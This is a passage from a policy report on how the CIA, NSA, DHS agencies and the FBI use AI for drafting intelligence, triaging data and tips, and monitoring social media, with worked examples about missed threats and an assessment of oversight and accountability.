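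Ellis promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". This is easy to believe when the software edits text but harder when it drafts key judgments, because choosing the main conclusions is a large part of an analyst's thinking. If it drafts three well-written conclusions and leaves out a fourth, the analyst has to notice the omission.

Accounts of the speech differ on whether the triage software is already running. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an enthusiastic account by someone who heard the speech, describes agents already scanning large streams of data as a "first-line filter". Defense One's more careful account describes help with triage as part of the plan for coworkers.

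### What is public about the report

Ellis also announced that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Journalists and the event's host described the report very differently. The reposted Politico story called it the agency's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". SCSP, the host, called it "AI-assisted" in its summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Semafor made the strongest claim in its headline, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), but the article said only that the report "may be" the first with no human involvement.

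Ellis said the CIA used AI to generate a report, but none of these accounts quotes him calling the report autonomous. Defense One does quote the phrase "autonomous mission partner" from his speech, but he was describing how the CIA would treat AI within a decade.

It is not publicly known whether a person reviewed the report. Ellis said the agency would make sure "human beings are the ones making key decisions", but he was talking about the future. In Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), a longer version of the Defense One story, the assurance that humans would stay involved also concerns the AI coworkers, not how the agency produced this report.

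The accounts also leave out the report's subject, its sources, who received it and whether it was accurate. Legal Tech Monitor calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the CIA branch that recruits and runs spies, but no other account supports this detail. If it is right, the report may have passed on what a source said, which is a simpler task than judging what a foreign government intends.

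Without these facts, an outsider cannot tell who would be responsible if the report missed something. If an analyst chose the sources and edited the text, that analyst can explain why something is absent. If software chose the sources and a person read only the finished draft, that person can answer for unclear writing or weak reasoning, but hardly for evidence the software never showed them. If nobody read the report before it went out, whoever approved the system is responsible.

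Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, suggested at the same event that analysts be free to experiment with AI, as long as unrefined output did not reach policymakers. This safeguard works only if the person who refines the output can tell what is wrong with it.

### What a reviewer can catch

In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant drafts this key judgment for an analyst: "The troops that Country A has moved to the border are very likely there for its annual exercise and will leave by the end of the month. We have high confidence in this judgment because three separate reports support it."

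| What the draft leaves out | Where a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|
| Any explanation other than an exercise | The draft itself |
| Who produced the three reports, and when | The draft itself |
| All three reports repeat one statement by Country A's defence ministry | The cited reports |
| The ministry said only that the troops "may" leave this month | The cited reports, in the original language |
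| A local news item about blood supplies arriving at a field hospital near the border | A new search, because the assistant ranked the item too low to use it |

A careful reviewer could spot the first two omissions without opening any sources. Finding the next two would take someone who reads the language perhaps an hour, and would remove the case for high confidence, since three copies of one official statement count as one source. A reviewer who checked every citation would still miss the most important omission, the blood supplies. They matter most because donated blood keeps for only a few weeks and soldiers on exercise seldom need much of it.

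Software that checks drafts against tradecraft standards would probably catch omissions visible in the draft. It might prompt the assistant to add a sentence such as "An attack is possible but unlikely." The draft would then meet the rule on alternatives even though nobody had looked for evidence of an attack. The reviewer would also have less reason to suspect a gap.

Human reviewers also let weak work through. According to a CIA press release (2026), the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products from the past decade in February 2026. A presidential advisory board had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed that they fell short. An automatic check might have caught some missing caveats or sources, but the complaint was also that the products were not independent of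 political considerations, which is much harder to test with a checklist. An automatic checker would apply one interpretation of that standard to every draft, so any slant in its instructions would affect more reports than a single editor's slant would.

### The case for moving quickly

Ratcliffe thinks the agency cannot wait until such problems are solved. In a speech on 30 June 2026, published by the CIA as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, he promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He argued that no approach to new technology is free of risk and that the United States' adversaries are adopting the technology too.

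Ratcliffe's strongest evidence is how slowly the agency bought technology. Before he took over, acquiring new technology for the whole agency took up to 24 months on average, and a security assessment then took at least nine more. The whole process often took three years or longer. At that pace, a language model ordered in 2023, when researchers were testing SmartBook, might have reached analysts in 2026. Ratcliffe wants the agency to complete most purchases within six months, and he reported nearly 400 purchases in half a year.

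Delaying the adoption of good tools also harms warning, because analysts miss things without them. But an agency can correct its course only after it notices an error. Analysts will soon complain about a slow chatbot or an invented quotation, but not about a relevant post that the chatbot never showed them. A smart risk on a triage tool would therefore have to include a way to detect misses, such as planting test threats in the material it screens. Ratcliffe did not mention one in his speech, though he said that good intelligence requires good judgment and that "only people can decide which path to follow".

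Some writers in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal, want changes that go beyond faster purchasing. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) called for research and development on new ways of working with AI, but acknowledged that their ideas depended on substantial advances in the technology. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, made a more urgent argument in *Software-Defined Intelligence* in September 2026. He said generative AI was adding to the pressure for "radical change" in how agencies meet their customers' demands. He described six forms of "software-defined intelligence" and proposed investments and policy changes to bring them about. He warned that without change, the agencies could become obsolete before they realised it.

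That is a forecast about institutions, and the trials covered so far can't confirm it. An agency may well lose influence if its customers get quicker answers elsewhere, but quicker answers don't necessarily contain fewer misses. The financial analysts whose forecast errors rose after they adopted AI are a reason to doubt that they do.

### How an assistant shapes the question

In the same journal's June 2026 issue, Debora Pfaff, an associate professor at National Intelligence University, warns that generative AI can shape analysis before an analyst judges anything. She argues that the agencies' earlier technology, such as new sensors and faster computers, mostly changed what went into analysis, while people still did the reasoning. Generative AI can propose explanations, combine patterns and write a narrative, so in her view it becomes a co-author of the reasoning.

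Pfaff compares an AI system's influence to that of a human colleague who affects how a team thinks about a problem without dictating the conclusion. But an AI system can do this repeatedly and consistently, on a much larger scale. She draws on Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking takes place across people, tools, documents and surroundings as well as inside individual minds.

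In the border example, the analyst might first ask the assistant why Country A has moved its troops. The assistant suggests three possible reasons: an exercise, a show of force before trade talks, or a response to a neighbour's manoeuvres. The analyst weighs all three fairly, reads the sources and writes the whole judgment herself, but she never considers an attack because the assistant did not list it. This failure differs from automation bias as experiments usually measure it, because she has not accepted a wrong answer.

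Pfaff also thinks analysts may give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, especially when they are short of time, and that junior analysts may learn less if they discuss problems with software instead of a mentor. She thinks AI may push analysts towards mainstream interpretations, but the workshops held by SCSP and ASPI led to the opposite forecast, that it would bring up evidence against established views. Both are plausible, and the effect may depend on whether the analyst asks for the most likely explanation or the strongest objection to it. Pfaff relies on theory and earlier research and did not run a test of her own. To support her view that AI cannot think, she cites language models' answers when asked whether they can reason. A model's description of itself is poor evidence, but her point about framing does not depend on it.

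Her proposals include more training, the use of several models, and firm requirements for dissent and alternative analysis. Her most concrete proposals concern record-keeping. She wants analysts to mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used. She also wants audit logs, validation steps and after-action reviews to establish when AI-derived judgments led to mistakes or inaccurate threat assessments.

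Labels would show readers where a sentence came from, but they would not reveal the framing in the border example, where the analyst wrote all the text. A log of her first question and the three suggested explanations would reveal it. To help investigate a miss, the log would also have to include items that the software found but ranked too low, such as the report about blood supplies. After-action reviews start from a known failure, so they would catch few of the misses that leave no trace.

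In *AI and expertise* (September 2026), a counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin describes intelligence as a delegation, which is a useful way to think about who answers for these failures. Policymakers cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or watch a terrorist group plan an attack, so they hand over both the sensing (collecting information) and the sense-making (working out what it means) to an intelligence service.

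An analyst who lets an assistant choose and summarise the reports delegates part of that work a second time. The policymaker has no practical way to check the result and probably does not know about the second delegation. The analyst can check it, at least in part, by going back to the sources. This is a good reason to hold the analyst responsible for the judgment, but only if the agency allows time to check. A manager who introduces an assistant and then doubles the number of reports due each week takes that time away and shares responsibility for what the analyst overlooks.

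### The NSA's plans for triage

Checking takes longer as the amount of material grows, and the National Security Agency (NSA) handles a vast amount, including intercepted foreign communications and signals from radar and weapons systems. David Imbordino, who heads its cybersecurity directorate, told a conference on 8 September 2026 that the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Comparing scattered pieces of information can take days or weeks with current methods, and he expected analysts would soon use AI to do it much faster. He was mostly describing plans and gave no error rates.

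The invented filter from the earlier worked example, which caught 19 of 20 threats among 1,000,000 items, shows what wider triage could gain and lose. Suppose it now covers 10,000,000 items, but reviewers still have time for only 10,000 flags. The agency would have to raise the threshold to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, and if the scores follow the same bell curves, sensitivity would fall from 95% to 81%. If the additional nine million items contain another 20 threats, the filter would catch about 32 of the 40, far more than the original 19, which supports Imbordino's case. But it would miss about four of the original 20 threats instead of one. If the additional items contain no threats, the only effect of wider triage would be to miss about three more threats.

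ExecutiveGov reported that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said using the models will always require a human to "double-, triple-check" and make sure the agency is complying with the law. He also said that a model cannot replace analysts' creative thinking, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. A legal check can stop the agency from using material it should not have, but even repeated legal checks would not reveal a threat that the software had ranked too low.

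### The breach of November 2026

The records an agency's software keeps of its analysts' work are also valuable to an adversary. In November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open-source intelligence. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who said the exposure was limited and did not involve classified networks or information. The article does not name the system, connect it to Osiris or report that it used AI.

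Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that such a system is valuable to an adversary because analysts' searches can reveal American intelligence "priorities and blind spots". He added that these systems are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the public internet. A group that knew which channels and phrases analysts searched for could switch channels or change its wording, and the agency would then miss posts it would once have found. Public reports of the breach do not indicate that this has happened.

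The risk complicates Pfaff's proposal for audit logs. A log detailed enough to explain a missed threat would record the analyst's questions, the explanations she considered and the reports she never opened. A hacker would learn more from it than from a list of searches. An agency could reduce the danger by moving the logs to a classified network, even if the tool has to work on the open internet.

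## Homeland Security's AI monitoring of social media and open sources

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs American border control and immigration enforcement, has to publish most of its list of AI tools, while the CIA can keep its own list secret. The 2025 DHS inventory, released in January 2026, lists 238 uses of AI, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS classes 35 of those 86 as high-impact, a government category that brings extra safeguards. In February 2025 the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported that DHS had at first left 66 uses out of earlier inventories, including a facial recognition system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

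### What the border agency's tool shows an officer

DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* (entry DHS-2538) covers a search tool that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has used since 1 January 2025. CBP bought it from a vendor, listed as NexisXplore. According to the entry, officers use it for targeted queries, to watch for threats or identify travellers who may need further inspection. The AI detects and translates text in social media and other public sources, and recognises objects and images.

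The officer sees possible matches in a single interface instead of running several searches by hand. A match might be another social media account belonging to the traveller, or a phone number or email address that CBP did not have. An analyst then checks these against government systems for "derogatory information", meaning anything that counts against the person. An officer or analyst has to review and verify the tool's output, which CBP says is never the sole basis for a decision.

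This review covers only the matches, so if the tool failed to find an account that a traveller held under a nickname, an officer would not see threats posted there. The tool could also raise a false alarm by attributing a stranger's account to a traveller with the same name. The only error CBP lists as a potential impact is a mislabelled object.

The entry contains no error rates. CBP writes that the vendor trained the model on many kinds of language to avoid bias against any group, but gives no results for any language. CBP also marks the tool as involving no personal information, which is odd because the software finds people's phone numbers. That answer may refer only to data that CBP stores.

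CBP could measure failed matches more easily than most agencies can measure missed threats, because account holders are easy to find. Testers could recruit 200 volunteers who each have one account under a nickname. If the tool failed to find 20 of those accounts, its miss rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. Real suspects may hide their accounts better than volunteers do, so the miss rate for suspects could be higher. The test would not measure whether officers recognise a threat in the accounts they see.

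### What the high-impact label requires

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the current rules on federal agencies' use of high-impact AI in April 2025. Under the rules, as quoted by Nextgov, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. An output can be a principal basis without being the sole one, so CBP's assurance does not exclude the tool from this category. Human review does not exclude it either. OMB presumes that several uses that fit CBP's tool are high-impact, including social media monitoring in law enforcement and risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country.

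The table compares OMB's minimum requirements with what CBP reported.

| Requirement | CBP's report |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment that reflects real-world outcomes | In progress |
| Impact assessment, signed by the official who accepts the risk | In progress |
| Review by someone in the agency who did not develop the tool | In progress |
| Monitoring for errors and harm after deployment | Protocols in development |
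| Regular training for operators | In progress |
| Fail-safe, where practicable | Not applicable |
| Human review and appeal for people affected, where appropriate | Established |
| Feedback from users and the public, where appropriate | In progress |

CBP was therefore still doing pre-deployment testing a year after it deployed the tool. This did not yet break the rules, which came out after the tool went into use and gave agencies until April 2026 to comply. Buying a tool from a vendor does not excuse an agency from testing it. An agency that cannot see the source code can query the tool and check the results, or give test data to the vendor.

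An agency that missed the deadline had to stop using the AI functions or obtain a waiver. Its chief AI officer can grant one after finding in writing that a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer has to renew each waiver every year, and the agency has to publish a summary. CBP's entry lists no waiver, but it dates from before the deadline, so it can't show whether CBP went on to finish the work, receive a waiver or switch the functions off. The next annual inventory should show which of these happened.

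The signature on the impact assessment helps establish who is accountable for a missed threat, because it ties a named official to the risk. CBP has not finished its assessment, so no official is yet required to have signed. The only safeguard CBP has completed is the appeal process, which addresses false alarms. Travellers can complain if an officer wrongly stops them, but nobody appeals because the software overlooked someone else.

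OMB exempts members of the Intelligence Community from these requirements, though it encourages them to comply, and separate memoranda cover AI in national security. Within DHS, the exemption covers the Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A), which belongs to the Intelligence Community, but not CBP. The requirements could therefore apply to a search tool at CBP but not to the same tool at I&A.

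### Traceable sources at the intelligence office

The DHS Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) passes intelligence between federal agencies and state and local police. Its Open Source Enterprise collects publicly available information, which may include personal details, and reports it to other parts of government, according to DHS's *010 Office of Intelligence and Analysis Open Source Enterprice*. *A New Vision for Domestic Intelligence* (Reynolds and Patel, 2023) counts an average of 1,100 open-source intelligence reports a year from 2018, almost all based on social media posts. It was written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University that is critical of I&A. The intelligence reports go to thousands of police agencies, although they contain raw intelligence that no analyst has fully evaluated.

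The office began testing language models cautiously. In June 2024 its second-ranking official, Avery Alpha, said staff were using unclassified models for first drafts of training and briefing materials, then adding classified material by hand. Defense One's *Homeland Security tests AI waters with tools for intel analysts* reports her conditions for going further: the tools would need strict security approval and protection against bias, analysts would have to be able to name "the actual originating source for every element of the argument", and a person would decide how much confidence to place in each piece of information. She gave no results from the tests, and drafting training material is a weak test of whether AI helps find threats.

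Her demand for sources is sensible, because the passages SmartBook cited fully supported only about seven in ten of its sentences. But an analyst can trace a claim to its source and still be wrong. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, I&A reported that anarchist extremists had placed piles of bricks in major cities to encourage violence. The source was an anonymous social media user, and journalists soon discredited the claim. Reynolds and Patel write that the office apparently ignored signs of the user's bias and never asked whether the photographs supported the story. It then repeated the claim in a finished intelligence product. A language model searching I&A's files could now find the claim in two official documents and cite both, even though both rely on one anonymous post.

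### Hyperbole and threats

I&A staff told the department's reviewers that they struggle to decide whether a statement is hyperbole or a threat they should report. The office's leaders agree that it is exceedingly difficult to find real threats among millions of posts that are often ambiguous and anonymous, and whose meaning depends on context.

After an unpopular immigration raid, 5,000 people might post some version of "burn that building down" when only one of them has bought petrol. The posts would look alike, and the evidence that would separate them, such as a purchase, a visit to the site or a previous arson, would mostly be outside the text. An analyst who knew only the wording and picked 50 posts to report would have a 1% chance of including the right one. If the analyst reported all 5,000, the police would learn only that many people are angry. A language model can process more of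 each user's earlier posts than a person has time to read, which may help, but it cannot detect a purchase that nobody mentioned online.

Working conditions at I&A made the judgment harder. Reynolds and Patel cite a quota system that encouraged collectors to report too much. A 2021 review by the department's lawyers found political pressure to produce reports and a poor understanding of the difference between a threat and constitutionally protected speech. Between 25 May and 24 August 2020, the office issued 366 open-source reports, about four a day. Three of them summarised tweets by journalists who had published leaked, unclassified documents about the department's operations. Despite this volume of reporting, the office failed to warn of the attack on the US Capitol less than five months later, on 6 January 2021.

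Officials can also broaden the definition of violence. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, called filming agents on operations and revealing their identities violence, according to Brewminate's *ICE is monitoring and tracking dissenters on social media*, a repost of a Brennan Center article. If a filter's designers adopted that definition, the software would flag many harmless posts, and each flag would count as a success.

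### The case for monitoring and the case against

Officials defend these tools mainly by pointing to the volume of data. CBP describes its tool as a way to search "vast amounts" of data quickly. ICE has licences for Zignal Labs, a platform that scans eight billion posts a day, according to Neowin's *ICE now using AI software*. An analyst who read one post every ten seconds for eight hours would read 2,880, so reading eight billion in a day would take about 2.8 million analysts. Without software, an agency would read a tiny sample and rely on tips.

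In an undated document seeking a monitoring contractor, ICE wrote that much of the threat activity against its staff began online and had since expanded to physical attacks on its buildings and on employees' homes. An agency that ignored a public post announcing such an attack would deserve criticism.

*How ICE and Other DHS Agencies Mine Social Media* (2019), a Common Dreams article by a Brennan Center author, reports that when DHS tried vetting people through their social media in 2016, it found few clear links to threats. It also reports that a 2017 audit found DHS was not measuring whether such programmes worked. The Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring* adds that officials often describe the programmes to Congress but rarely discuss their effectiveness or risks.

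Reynolds and Patel report that finished intelligence products in 2019 and 2020 cited fewer than 10% of I&A's open-source reports. They also report that the FBI complained about the "crap" the office was reporting as threats, and that the department's lawyers found "at best, anecdotal evidence" that the reports were valuable to the FBI or local police. The citation figure is weaker evidence of low value than it looks, because the reports are meant partly as quick warnings to police, who do not write intelligence products. The FBI's complaint carries more weight because the FBI was a customer for the reports.

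The Brennan Center's evidence has limits too. Reynolds and Patel read more than 25 of the office's finished reports, made public through leaks or information requests, so the worst ones may be overrepresented. Most of their cases concern people searching social media before current language models existed. Newer software might find more threats, but it would also reach many more lawful speakers. Even if a system flagged only one harmless post in a million, scanning eight billion posts a day would produce about 8,000 false alarms daily.

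A false alarm can have lasting effects. During the 2020 protests in Portland, DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis compiled files on people whom police had arrested or cited, some for nonviolent offences. Investigators reviewed at least 43 of the files, which included passport numbers and immigration status. The office also collected the names of protesters' friends and followers, possibly hundreds or thousands of people. DHS could answer its critics by publishing how many real threats it found only through monitoring and how many people it investigated by mistake, but it has published neither figure.

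### What ICE asked contractors to watch

In December 2026 several news sites reported that ICE planned to monitor social media in real time. They were repeating the findings of an investigation that the *Christian Science Monitor* and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, published on 1 December. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) dates the documents behind the investigation to May and August 2025. ICE had moved beyond planning by September 2025, when it gave the company Amivero a three-year order worth up to $8.19 million, according to *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (YAC News, 2026), which cites federal contract data.

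Some retellings also exaggerated in another way. Wilkins (2026), in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*, describes a plan to watch Americans' feeds for signs of dissent, though he also quotes the stated purpose of identifying "potential threats and dangerous activities" that could disrupt ICE's work. The tasks go well beyond that purpose, however. The May document called for contractors to cover "all social media activities" on nine platforms, summarise negative references to ICE every day and rate posts as positive, neutral or negative. They could also use facial recognition, look for deleted posts and draw up psychological profiles.

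Rating posts by their attitude to ICE is a poor way to find attackers, because a harmless post such as "ICE is a disgrace" would rate as negative and a possible threat such as "see you at the field office on Friday" would rate as neutral. ICE's privacy assessment from August 2025 describes narrower searches that use "threat-based keywords". These would exclude most ordinary criticism but still flag hyperbole and miss coded language.

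Amivero has an average of 15 full-time staff on the work. At ten seconds a post, they could together read about 43,000 posts a day, so search terms and software must select nearly everything they see. Maxwell notes that contractors have to file daily reports even when they have no activity to describe. This requirement could be healthy if ICE accepts "nothing found" as an answer, but it could recreate the pressure of I&A's quotas if ICE judges contractors by how much they find.

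DHS denied conducting mass surveillance and said it respects civil liberties while investigating crime. It cited an 8,000% increase in death threats against officers but would not give the annual counts, YAC News reports. Without those counts, the increase could be from one threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer at DHS, said that threats against officers could not justify collecting personal information wholesale. Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at a privacy group, said in the original investigation that ICE seemed to be using the threats as an excuse to pursue people who "say things that the agency doesn't like", according to EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’*.

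In one case from the investigation, two agents approached a New York content creator at the polling site where she was working and asked her to remove a post identifying an ICE agent who had shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. DHS later alleged that she had published the agent's home address, which she denies, and she has reportedly not faced charges. She learned that ICE had seen her post, but according to the privacy assessment, people whose information ICE collects will receive no notice, so they would have difficulty appealing against a record they do not know exists.

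ICE also wants social media searches for its ordinary enforcement work. In October 2025 it asked companies about research services to help locate people it was targeting and find their addresses, vehicles and associates, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* (2025). A contractor that is good at finding a named person's address may still be bad at spotting an unknown attacker.

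### Errors after the analyst has found something

Even when collection and triage pick up a threat, officials still need to receive an accurate report of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how I&A leads the department's ten intelligence offices, including itself. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2025) describes the organisation that AI-assisted reports would have to pass through, although AI is not its subject.

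Since 2013, department policy has required I&A each year to prepare a joint intelligence budget, a ranked list of priorities and an evaluation of the other offices. I&A first produced the evaluation in fiscal year 2024 and the budget in fiscal year 2025. The priority lists guide what analysts look for, but earlier ones were irregular or did not match national priorities. GAO blamed inattention by the office's leaders.

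GAO also found that analysts had no reliable way to get drafts to the right expert. Officials in eight of the nine other offices said I&A generally had no process for this, so analysts relied on personal contacts. Requests went to the wrong people or were never sent. Analysts told GAO that the lack of coordination had led to published errors, including a factually wrong product issued under the department's seal. GAO spoke to selected groups of analysts, so it could not estimate how common such errors were. If analysts used a tool to draft reports faster, more drafts would go through the same weak review.

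DHS agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations:

- Set procedures and deadlines for the annual joint budget.
- Do the same for the annual list of priorities.
- Do the same for the programme reviews and the annual evaluation.
- Plan how to finish a long-running study of intelligence training and carry out its recommendations.
- Make sure every office uses the new process for sending drafts to experts.
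- Clarify which units count as intelligence programmes.
- Set procedures and deadlines for updating the list of those units, last revised in 2016.

Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) sent out a list of expert reviewers in June 2025, too late for GAO to judge whether the list worked. Officials expected to finish guidance on the budget and priorities by December 2026.

### Fewer privacy assessments and a blocked inspector

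Most of what outsiders know about these tools comes from the department's internal watchdogs. Federal law requires an agency to publish a privacy impact assessment before it buys or builds a system that collects information about the public. CBP issued one for its social media monitoring in 2019, according to *New Privacy Impact Assessment from Homeland Security* (2019). The agency began using its current AI tool nearly six years later.

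New assessments have become rarer. FedScoop's *DHS-built surveillance apparatus to surge in year ahead, documents show* (2026) counted 24 in 2024, eight in 2025 and none in 2026 up to its publication. It appeared during a partial government shutdown that began on 14 February, which may explain part of the gap in 2026 but not the fall in 2025. DHS had not cut back on buying technology, and it planned to award hundreds of millions of dollars in contracts for detection and tracking in 2026. FedScoop also cites a *Wired* report that the department removed privacy officers after they objected to the mislabelling of records, which would have kept those records from the public.

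In February 2026 the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, began an audit that includes how DHS manages and protects personal information. Soon afterwards he told Congress in a letter that the department "has systematically obstructed the work" of his office by blocking access to records and systems, FedScoop reports. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, opened an investigation into the allegation and into warnings from the department's top lawyer against talking to Congress.

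The dispute affects oversight of missed threats as well as privacy. If CBP's tool failed to return a dangerous account, the inspector general's office would be one of the few bodies outside CBP's chain of command that could ask for the search records.

Oversight was already weak before 2025. Reynolds and Patel cite a 2022 inspector general's report that found I&A lacked comprehensive policies for collecting open-source intelligence and protecting privacy. In that case, the inspector general could examine the office's work and publish the problems it found.

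## The FBI's use of AI to sort tips

On 5 January 2018, a person close to Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's public tip line. The caller described Cruz's guns, his desire to kill people, his erratic behaviour and his disturbing social media posts, and warned that he might attack a school. The following month, Cruz killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida.

Under FBI procedures, staff should have assessed the call as a potential threat to life and forwarded it to the Miami field office, according to a bureau statement reproduced in ABC13's *FBI failed to investigate tip on school shooter*. Staff did neither, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *FBI Received A Tip Last Month About Florida Shooting Suspect* (2018). The warning had reached the right agency and someone there had listened to it. The first failure was in the assessment, which left nobody in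 Miami with a reason to look for Cruz.

The FBI had also received an earlier warning, in 2017, about a YouTube comment in which somebody using the name Nikolas Cruz said he was going to be "a professional school shooter". The FBI investigated but did not establish who had written the comment, according to MPR News' *FBI says it failed to investigate tip on Florida suspect* (2018). The January tip was far easier to follow up because the caller knew Cruz.

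### How the FBI takes in and scores a tip

In 2018, staff at the FBI's call centre in West Virginia took calls and forwarded credible tips that needed investigation to a field office (Associated Press, 2018). They could refer threats against politicians to the Secret Service, and did not pass on some tips that involved no crime. Before the centre opened in 2012, each field office handled its own tips, which could overwhelm its agents.

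The National Threat Operations Center, also in West Virginia, now does this work. It received an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). That September, Paul Abbate, then the FBI's deputy director, told a conference that more than 7,000 had arrived in a single day, a record. He said the bureau was using AI to prioritise them "so that nothing is missed", the newspaper reported.

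The software is called Complaint Lead Value Probability. The Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, dates the software's introduction to September 2019 in its 2023 inventory of AI tools. The software estimates the probability that a tip has "lead value", meaning that staff would refer it to another agency, enter it in Guardian (the FBI's threat-tracking system) or treat it as a threat to life. It scores the text of online tips but only a synopsis of calls, so a call about someone with guns could score lower if the synopsis mentions "erratic behaviour" but omits the guns.

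The software learned from earlier reviewers' decisions, some of which were wrong. It predicts which tips reviewers would consider worth pursuing, so if they had often closed tips like the one about Cruz, it would give such tips low scores unless somebody corrected the records before training.

The FBI has since added other AI tools. Its director, Kash Patel, wrote in May 2026 that AI transcribes each call, drafts a summary and searches the database for related complaints, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026). Every tip also receives a lead value. The search could help an examiner who has not found a related warning. It might have shown the YouTube comment alongside the January call. An examiner can check the summary against the transcript, but one with hundreds of calls waiting may read only the summary.

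### Does a person or the software read first?

Most of the evidence shows that the software ranks tips before an examiner assesses them. In an earlier inventory, the Department of Justice wrote that the highest-priority tips are "first in the queue for human review". Patel likewise wrote that the lead value brings the most threatening calls to examiners' attention.

Cynthia Kaiser, an official in the FBI's cyber division, said that language models "also go over" the synopses and help "fill in the cracks", according to IT Brew's *Here's how federal law enforcement officials are actually using AI* (2024). This makes it sound as if the models give tips a second reading, but she may have meant only that software and people both look at each tip. The inventories, which are more specific, describe a ranking tool and don't mention rechecking tips that a person has closed.

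How much the ranking matters depends on how the tip arrived.

| Source of the tip | What the software does | Does a person assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Scores the synopsis and sets its place in the queue | Yes, according to officials |
| Online tip | Scores the text and sets its place in the queue | Yes, according to officials |
| Social media post directed to the FBI | Scores the post and forwards it only if it is above a threshold | Only if it passes the threshold |

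Jacqueline Maguire, who led the FBI's science and technology branch, gave the assurance about calls and online tips. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* quotes her as saying "we continue to have a human assess every tip". Her statement cannot cover social media posts below the threshold. Patel later said that if the FBI "had just humans look at it, we would never sift through them all". Both statements can be true if AI makes each assessment much quicker, but then it matters how closely examiners look at tips with low scores.

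Internal emails that FedScoop obtained through a records request suggest that the FBI planned to give some tips less attention. In September 2019 an FBI computer specialist discussed two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow". The specialist expected the software to spare staff "multiple reviews on junk tips", but warned colleagues not to expect it to catch everything. On this reading, people would still see every tip, but the software would help decide which ones they reviewed again. The emails do not establish that the FBI adopted the workflow in that form.

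### What happens to 1,000 tips

Suppose 1,000 tips arrive and five are real threats. A careful reader recognises a threat 80% of the time, and the software ranks four of the five threats in its top 200. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the readers and the software make mistakes independently of one another.

| Arrangement | Readings by staff | Threats recognised, on average |
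|---|---|---|
| Staff read every tip, without software | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| Staff read every tip, then reread any they closed that are in the software's top 200 | up to 1,200 | 4.6 |
| Software ranks the tips, and staff read all of them carefully | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| Software ranks the tips, and staff skim the lowest 800 | 1,000 | 3.6 |
| Software ranks the tips, and staff read only the top 200 | 200 | 3.2 |
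| Staff read 200 tips in order of arrival | 200 | 0.8 |

When staff read every tip first, they find four threats and mistakenly close one, on average. The software then has an 80% chance of sending the closed threat back for a second reading, and the second reader has an 80% chance of recognising it, so this step finds another 0.64 threats on average. The software cannot cause the other four to be missed, because staff have already sent them to a field office. If its scores were useless, the FBI would lose only the time spent rereading.

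This holds only if the first readers stay as careful as before. They may read faster if they know that software will check behind them, and rereading takes time away from other work. The FBI's software might also add less than 0.64, because it learned from reviewers' decisions and may miss the same threats they do. Training it on tips that preceded real attacks would help, but there are few such tips.

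Ranking can cause staff to miss a threat even when nobody closes a tip unread. The 3.6 in the table is based on the assumption that staff who skim recognise only 40% of threats, so they are half as likely to find the one threat with a low score. In the earlier detection formula, skimming lowers u, the chance of finding a threat that the software did not flag. Reading only the top 200 tips reduces u to zero.

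Ranking is still far better than reading in order of arrival when staff don't have time to read everything. With time for only 200 tips, they would recognise 3.2 threats on average instead of 0.8. The FBI therefore has a reasonable case for filtering social media posts if it could otherwise read only a small and arbitrary share of them. But a low-scoring threat that arrived first thing in the morning would go unread, whereas staff working in order of arrival would have opened it.

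The 2019 workflow falls between these cases. If two people read every tip independently, together they would recognise 4.8 of the five threats on average. Cancelling the second reading for the 800 lowest-scoring tips would reduce this to about 4.6. This small loss could be worth accepting if the FBI used the saved time well. The loss would grow if the software ranked threats badly or if the remaining reader trusted a low score.

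The Parkland tip needed the second reading. Ranking might have brought the call to an examiner sooner, but a person had already taken it and missed its significance. A high score could have prompted that person to reconsider. A separate check of closed tips would have given someone else a chance to catch the mistake in the weeks before the attack.

### What the inspector general found

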